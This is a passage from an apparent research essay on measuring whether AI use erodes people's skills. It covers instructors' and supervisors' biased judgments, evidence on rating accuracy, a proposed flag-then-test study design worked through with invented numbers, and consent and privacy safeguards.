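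Protzko and Schooler's explanation is that people who are good at something notice when others are not, and remember the past as if everyone had been like them. The more people said they enjoyed reading, the more they remembered their childhood friends enjoying it, even after the researchers accounted for how well-read the participants were. If the same is true of instructors, they are badly placed to compare generations, because they are unusually good at the subject they teach. A professor who found pointers easy at 19 may remember classmates finding them easy too.

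The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. Protzko and Schooler tested it in a further study by telling 1,500 other adults, at random, that they were either very well-read or very poorly read. This had a tiny effect on how much people remembered enjoying reading as children, and through that on how much decline they saw, but it did not change how they remembered their friends. The average participant saw no decline in intelligence. Natasha Rajah, a psychologist at McGill University, told Popular Science that the results differ from earlier research, in which people remember their past selves as worse than their present ones.

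Instructors also differ from these participants in that they usually compare this year's class with one they taught a few years ago, not with their childhood friends, and many have kept the marks. In a later study of 1,264 adults, *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, Protzko and Schooler (2022) found that older people saw more decline in almost every trait they were asked about, including work ethic and self-sufficiency. But people who scored higher on self-sufficiency did not see significantly more decline in it, so the earlier pattern did not clearly appear for the trait that is perhaps closest to being able to work without AI.

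People also tend to blame technology that is new to them. For *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023), Protzko and Schooler gave 1,500 Americans a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which were contributing to a decline in young people. About 73% chose social media, and 3% chose calculators. On average, people were 56% more likely to blame something they had not experienced while growing up. This was partly because everyone blames newer things more. When the researchers compared answers about the same item, the effect shrank by more than half but remained. It also appeared among the 63 participants with doctorates.

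The survey took place in December 2019 and did not ask about AI. Respondents were also told that children appear to be in decline, so the survey measured what they blamed for it rather than whether they would have seen a decline unprompted. Still, hardly any current instructors grew up with chatbots, so this bias would lead nearly all of them to blame AI too much. This doesn't mean that new technologies are harmless, and Protzko and Schooler are careful not to claim that they are.

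Akbar and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Many educators learned the foundations of programming before AI tools were widely available and only later learned to work with them. Today's students can't follow that order, so instructors have little experience of their own for judging which struggles are still necessary. They may overrate a skill because they worked hard for it, or underrate one they have had so long that they no longer notice using it, as when they see at a glance that an AI has chosen the wrong library.

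Views about which skills matter are also changing quickly. One workshop participant had designed a course on reading code because she expected students to read far more code than they write. Six months later, after a week in which one AI model wrote code and another reviewed it, she no longer thought they would need that skill. If she had reported on her students' code reading both times, her answers might have changed even if the students' skill had not.

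Publicity about AI probably adds to instructors' expectations of harm, but this too is a conjecture. In the 2019 survey, the link between experience and blame depended on whether people answered the questions about their own childhood first or last. This hints that such judgments are easy to influence, so several years of headlines could affect them too. The headlines could also make instructors look harder and find real problems they would otherwise have missed.

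### What instructors see directly

Many of these errors matter much less for instructors who run supervised exams. These instructors see students perform unassisted, often for several years in a row, and have written marks that aren't affected by polished homework or rosy memories of earlier classes. The most important condition is that the exams stay similar from year to year.

Some workshop participants had seen strong projects alongside declining results on written tests of the basics, and large-scale ALEKS records show the same divergence between unsupervised and supervised tests. ALEKS scores don't depend on anyone's memory or on who comes to office hours, so instructors are unlikely to be imagining the pattern. But the agreement is weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because the pandemic could explain both the instructors' reports and the ALEKS results.

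Instructors can also learn a lot from watching a student work. In one course, students had to answer questions about code they had submitted. Those who had written it themselves knew where to look and answered within 30 seconds, while the others spent the full ten minutes searching through their submission. Workshop participants recommended asking students to change or extend the code on the spot, because students can rehearse an explanation. A nervous student may still do badly, but an instructor in the room may notice the nerves.

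Another participant noticed that a student in the 90th percentile on homework was in the 70th on an oral assessment. Comparing percentiles is more informative than comparing raw marks, because a harder test lowers everyone's marks without changing their order. The drop suggests that this student depends on outside help more than classmates do, or is worse at speaking. If AI had weakened the whole class equally, percentiles would stay the same and the comparison would not detect the loss.

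The instructor of a 700-student systems programming course gave the workshop an account that mixes good observation with guesswork. Her students did an open-ended project, and she graded a written explanation and a short video instead of the code. More students failed the in-person tests than before. When she finally looked at the code, she saw immediately that it did not meet the specification, but she doubted her teaching assistants could have seen this without a lot of training. She concluded that the students had not been cheating but had deluded themselves into thinking they were learning.

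The failure rate is on record, and an expert who has read the code can reliably judge that it was poor. The instructor's doubt about the assistants is a useful warning for anyone collecting observer reports, because in a large course the person who signs the report may not have read the work. It is much harder for her to know what the students believed about their own learning, though she could have found out by asking them to predict their scores before the test. It is harder still to know whether AI was responsible, because the project may simply have given students less practice at what the tests covered, and she had no similar class without AI for comparison.

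## Using observers' reports in a deployment study

Instructors who run supervised exams have four advantages as observers. They know what standard to expect, see the same students repeatedly, sometimes see them work unassisted, and can compare them with similar students. Most observers in a deployment study, which follows people using AI in ordinary life or work, lack at least one of these advantages.

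| Observer | Known standard | Repeated views | Unassisted work | Comparable peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | Course goals and marking scheme | Weekly for a term | Supervised exams | A class doing the same tasks |
| Work supervisor | Clear in some jobs, vague in others | Often for years | Rare, apart from meetings and outages | Few, often with different duties |
| Code reviewer | The code has to work and be readable | Often several times a week | Almost none | Programmers on the same project |
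| Senior clinician | Guidelines and later test results | Daily, until the trainee moves on | At the bedside, if the AI is off | Trainees at the same stage |
| Nobody (chatbot user alone at home) | Whatever the user finds good enough | Only the user's own | Only if the user chooses to try | None |

Unassisted work is hardest to find outside a classroom. AI may have written any part of an employee's reports, so a supervisor reading them has the same difficulty as an instructor marking homework. The supervisor learns more about the employee's own skill when the employee has to respond on the spot, for example in a client meeting.

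A code reviewer, who checks colleagues' changes before they become part of a product, examines work more closely than most supervisors do. But the reviewer may never see a line that the author wrote without AI. The reviewer could learn more by asking in person why the author chose a particular approach, because an author replying in writing could ask the AI for the answer.

Senior clinicians can question trainees at the bedside, but to find out whether a trainee can plan treatment unaided, they would have to ask for the trainee's own plan before the AI gives its answer. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a trainee planning treatment for a complex fracture with an AI that immediately classifies the injury and recommends how to fix it. The trainee may become good at checking such answers without learning to produce one. A senior surgeon who hears only the finished plan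 could easily miss this. *Deskilling dilemma* adds that trainees often know the technology better than the faculty who supervise them, so a senior may not recognise what the AI contributed.

Seeing the same person for years can also bias an observer. A study summarised in the American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* found that supervisors gave higher ratings to subordinates they had worked with longer. The supervisors most likely to notice a decline may therefore also rate it the most leniently.

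Some supervisors will also have little reason to report a decline in skill. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how much a worker uses AI. The model assumes that skill grows with practice and fades when the AI does the work, so an analyst who uses AI half the time eventually settles at half their potential. Under these assumptions, AI can raise output now and lower it later. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's results will accept a bigger later loss than a worker with a long career ahead would. If that manager encouraged the AI use, reporting the loss would also mean admitting to a bad decision.

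People who use a chatbot alone at home may have no observer. A partner might notice that someone now consults the chatbot before every decision, but would rarely know how good the advice was or how well the person would have decided alone. For personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using surveys and repeated measurements days or weeks later to see how things turned out. Researchers could also invite home users to take tests. Observers' reports can cover only some of a chatbot's users, and a rate estimated from employees and students may not hold for the rest.

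### How well supervisors' ratings match performance

In the 1980s the US Air Force looked for a cheaper substitute for practical tests of its staff. *Assessing the Substitutability of Surrogate Measures of Job Performance* (Laue, Teachout and Harville, 1992) analysed results for 1,491 airmen in eight jobs, including jet engine mechanics and air traffic controllers. Each airman carried out tasks from the job while a trained examiner marked every step as right or wrong. After an hour of training in rating, the airmen and their supervisors also rated the airmen's proficiency from 1 to 5. The table shows each alternative's average correlation with the hands-on test across the jobs.

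| Alternative measure | Correlation with the hands-on test |
|---|---|
| Interview in which the airman explains each step | 0.73 |
| Written test of job knowledge | 0.59 |
| Final grade in technical training | 0.40 |
| Supervisor's ratings (three forms) | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Airman's own ratings (three forms) | 0.29 to 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.29 means that a supervisor would pick the more skilled of two random airmen about 59% of the time. By the same calculation, the average teacher would pick the better of two students about 70% of the time. The supervisors were also no more accurate than the airmen themselves, which casts some doubt on METR's advice to ask managers instead of workers about AI's effects. But METR was concerned with productivity, which managers may judge better than technical skill.

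Asking supervisors narrower questions hardly helped. Their ratings of the specific tasks in the test correlated with test scores at 0.29, compared with 0.33 for ratings of broader areas of the job and 0.25 for a single overall rating. The ratings may have measured something slightly different from the test. Supervisors rated how consistently an airman met the standard, while the test measured what the airman could do with an examiner watching, so a capable but careless mechanic would do well on the test and deserve a poor rating.

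Laue and colleagues also found that the measures clustered by source, with separate groups for self-ratings, supervisors' ratings and test scores. Campbell and Fiske had warned about this pattern, in which scores depend more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured.

The interview results came much closer to those of the hands-on test. The airmen could point to tools and equipment but could not consult manuals, and trained examiners scored each step of their explanations. An observer who asks someone to talk through a task may also learn more than one who fills in a rating form. But the Air Force interviews cost as much to develop as the hands-on tests, and an informal chat would probably be less accurate.

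Civilian research also shows that ratings are a poor substitute for other measures. In *People performance definitions and measures*, Barends, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) reviewed several meta-analyses and concluded that ratings correlate only weakly with objective measures such as sales or output. But objective measures can also mislead. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases will have more complications than colleagues, and a good supervisor will know that the cases explain the difference. Barends and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of evidence.

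In a meta-analysis of 23 studies, Heneman (1986) also found that supervisors' ratings matched results more closely when they compared employees with one another than when they used an absolute scale. Barends and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite conclusion, apparently by mistake. Heneman's finding is a reason to choose observers who oversee several people doing similar work. But rankings miss a decline that affects the whole team, so observers also need to compare each person's current work with their earlier work.

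Adding a second observer helps somewhat. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlated at 0.65. The average of two ratings would have a reliability of about 0.79. But if both supervisors rely on the employee's reputation, or both admire the same AI-written reports, averaging won't remove the error they share. Employees may also disagree with their supervisors. The meta-analysis *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* found a correlation of only 0.22 between supervisors' ratings and self-ratings across 37,752 people.

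Senior doctors have more chances than most supervisors to watch people work, yet their ratings can also miss differences that matter. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared new hospital doctors' exam scores and training ratings with their patients' later outcomes. According to the American Board of Internal Medicine's *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths*, patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on the exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. The training programmes' ratings showed no such relationship, even when they covered medical knowledge, which the exam also tests. The board runs the exam and employs several of the researchers, so it has an interest in the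 result. Ratings of doctors about to qualify may also have varied too little to predict much.

Combining methods can produce more reliable scores. *Programmatic assessment and competency development in postgraduate medical education* describes an Irish surgical programme that used workplace assessments, practical exams and interviews. The combined scores had a reliability of 0.89.

### Skilled users in the logs, learners in the experiments

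Usage logs could supplement observers' reports, but Fan argues that data on everyday AI use come mainly from people applying skills they already have, while experiments mainly test people who are still learning. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap, where stock means existing skill and formation means building new skill. A company that applied the Turkish pupils' exam results to its professional users would be estimating de-skilling from evidence that learners had failed to build a skill.

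To illustrate the point about everyday use, Fan combined data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations, with the education requirements of 670 US occupations. A measure of AI exposure averaged 12–13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and less than 1% in those that require little preparation.

These figures describe occupations, not individual users, as Fan acknowledges, and even a professional may be learning something new. Coursework accounts for about one in eight conversations on a major chatbot platform, so the logs include many students, but they do not record which users are learning.

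Fan proposes to close the gap by linking consenting students' chatbot conversations to their test results, much as the Estonian trial is doing. Students would take a test before the study. Software would then classify each turn of their conversations by topic and by whether the student or the AI did the planning, writing, monitoring, checking and correcting. Students would also take tests without AI on the same topics, including unfamiliar problems, some immediately and some after a delay.

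People would have to check the software's classifications by hand. In a pilot, Fan sorted job tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using only the first verb in each description. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with the verb method (0.49). If the software made similar errors when classifying conversations, it could hide a link between how students use AI and what they learn.

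The study would need thousands of students. Fan plans for effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, because everyday use varies and students also turn to other tools. The simplest comparison of two equal groups needs about 800 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and about 3,100 for an effect of 0.1. The study would need more than this because some students would drop out and students on the same course tend to have similar results.

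Fan proposes a separate experiment to test whether AI causes any difference in test scores. It would randomly assign each student to an AI that gives answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts or evaluates them.

Both parts of the plan leave out most of the skilled users who, according to Fan, dominate the logs. Many of these users have supervisors, reviewers or senior colleagues who could help researchers find out whether the users are losing skills.

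### Observers first, then tests

Researchers could have such observers report on everyone in the study, then test a random sample of the people they flag and another of the people they don't. The tests show how common skill loss is and how accurate the flags are.

The study has to start by testing participants' skills to set a baseline. Most participants will have used AI already, so the baseline can't show what skill they lost earlier, but it lets researchers measure later losses. Ordinary performance records are a poor substitute for these tests. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis, estimated the test-retest reliability of objective performance measures in complex jobs at only 0.50. Someone whose sales fall, for example, may simply have lost a client. Researchers should use equally difficult tests each time, and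 count a lower score as a decline only if the drop exceeds the usual variation in people's scores.

Observers should then report dated cues rather than verdicts such as "AI is making her worse." Researchers can check a report like "On 12 March she couldn't explain why her own query returned duplicate rows, and last autumn she fixed a similar one in a few minutes." In *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals*, 58.9% of consultants agreed that AI could lead to overreliance or de-skilling. Like the faculty forecasts, that figure doesn't show which doctor had lost which skill, or when.

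The form should also ask whether AI was available at the time and how colleagues handle similar tasks. It needs an option for "I have not seen this person work without AI", because otherwise researchers would treat a lack of information as a lack of problems. The researchers should decide in advance which cues count as a flag. Observers shouldn't see the test scores before they report, and whoever marks the tests shouldn't know who was flagged.

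Next, the researchers draw people at random from the flagged and unflagged groups and test them without AI. They shouldn't rely on volunteers, because the people who depend most on AI may be the least willing to work without it, as METR's experience with programmers suggests. Paying participants would help, but the researchers should still report how many people in each group refused. Anyone whose score has fallen could be tested again after a month of regular practice to show how quickly the skill returns.

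To measure overreliance, the researchers also need to see participants work with an AI that is sometimes wrong. They could plant harmless errors in practice material, such as the summary of a fictional meeting. If participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, the researchers can calculate RSR, the share of right answers participants keep when the AI is wrong. In the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, business professor Alva Taylor similarly recommends that firms test whether staff can still detect errors, not just check the quality of their output.

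Researchers should keep planted errors out of real medical records, contracts and products, where somebody might act on them. They should also tell participants at the start that some material will contain mistakes. This warning will probably make participants more careful than usual, so the study may understate everyday overreliance.

Finally, the study needs a comparison group. A company introducing a new AI tool could create one by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams several months before the others. The difference between the teams would then show the effect of the new tool, but not of the AI they already use.

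### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a study has 2,000 users, and observers flag 15% of them. Researchers test 150 flagged and 150 unflagged users, and find that 40% of the flagged group and 10% of the unflagged group have declined since their baseline.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Tested | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Declined, among those tested | 60 | 15 | 75 |
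| Declined, estimated for all users | 120 | 170 | 290 |

A quarter of the people tested have declined (75 of 300), but this overstates the problem because half of those tested had a flag. The estimate has to give each group its real share of the users:

0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.145, or 14.5%

The standard error is √(0.15² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 150 + 0.85² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 150), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 10% to 19%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where each person tested represents about 11 users.

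Observers flagged only 120 of the 290 users who declined (41%), and with samples of this size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%. They also flagged 180 users who have not declined. Because this number is close to the 170 declines they missed, the share of users flagged (15%) nearly matches the share who declined (14.5%).

News stories about AI and skill loss could make observers more suspicious and raise the flag rate, even if nobody's skill changed. Before the stories, observers wrongly flagged 180 of the 1,710 users who had not declined, or 10.5%. If they wrongly flagged 25% of those users afterward, there would be about 428 false flags. With the same 120 correct flags, the overall flag rate would rise to about 27%, and a company that tracked only flags would conclude that de-skilling had almost doubled.

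New tests would correct the mistake. They would now show that about 22% of the flagged users and 12% of the unflagged ones had declined, and weighting the two groups by their new sizes would again give an overall rate of 14.5%.

If the company wanted only this percentage, it wouldn't need observers. Testing 300 users chosen entirely at random would give an interval of about 10.5% to 18.5%, slightly narrower than the one above. The two-stage study could narrow the interval a little further by testing about 67 flagged and 233 unflagged users, but the improvement would hardly justify collecting 2,000 reports.

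Observers' reports help researchers find more cases of decline to study. Researchers who test equal numbers of flagged and unflagged users find 75 people who have declined, compared with about 44 in a random sample of the same size. They can also learn which cues accompany a real decline. If being unable to explain one's own code predicts a lower score but slow replies do not, for example, the company could ask observers whether users can explain their code and stop asking about slow replies.

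None of this shows how much of the decline AI caused. Suppose 8% of 300 similar people without the AI tool also declined. The difference would be 6.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 12, so AI could account for most of the decline or very little of it. The company would need larger groups to find out.

### Costs, consent and surveillance

The tests take a lot of time. The Air Force needed four to eight hours per person for its hands-on tests and interviews. Baseline tests add to the total because nobody knows in advance whom the observers will flag. In the example, all 2,000 users would need a baseline test, unless the researchers limited the study to a random 1,000, of whom about 150 would later be flagged. The smaller study would still require 1,000 baseline tests and 300 later tests, plus 600 tests for a comparison group of 300 people. Testing would take 1,900 hours if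 each test lasted one hour, and 11,400 hours if each lasted six.

Observers' reports are cheaper, but they still require time from supervisors and senior clinicians, which is expensive. At ten minutes for each of 1,000 people, one round takes about 167 hours.

Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, proposes five standards for choosing between measures: cost, validity, reliability, acceptability to the people involved, and whether a measure stays accurate after extensive use. Observers' reports are especially vulnerable on the last standard. Barends and colleagues found that supervisors give higher ratings when the ratings affect pay or promotion than when they are only for helping employees develop. If a flag could cost someone a bonus, a kind supervisor might stop reporting problems, and a hostile one might look for them. The flag rate would then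 change for reasons unrelated to skill, as it did with the news stories.

A manager preparing to dismiss an employee would also want a dated list of that employee's failures. Employees who suspect the reports will be used this way may avoid asking questions in front of the observer or hide how much they use AI. Combining the reports with chat logs and test scores would make the record far more intrusive, because people ask chatbots about their health and marriages as well as their work.

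Fan's safeguards for students address several of these dangers. Students could opt out without academic penalty. A separate research team would control the data, so that instructors who assign grades and staff who handle discipline could not use them. Nobody could use the classifications for important decisions about an individual. The team would delete the records after a fixed time and check whether the software makes more mistakes with multilingual students or students with disabilities, whose effort it is especially likely to misread.

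A workplace study would need at least as much protection. Observers could send their reports directly to outside researchers, who would give the employer and the AI company only totals for large groups, because in a team of four even a total can reveal whose skills have declined. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service should not count as consent to having one's supervisor file reports, and an employee may find it hard to refuse a request from the boss. The researchers should therefore ask each person for consent directly and not tell the employer who refused. Fan considers it essential to design such a study with students and teachers, and admits that the current proposal lacks their input. Employees and their representatives should have the same role in a workplace study.

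Even with these protections, confidentiality may endanger patients if a test suggests that a surgeon can no longer operate safely when the AI fails. Researchers could tell the surgeon privately and arrange supervised practice, but they can't promise complete confidentiality if they would break it to prevent serious harm. They have to decide before the first test when they would break it, and explain this to everyone they ask to take part.
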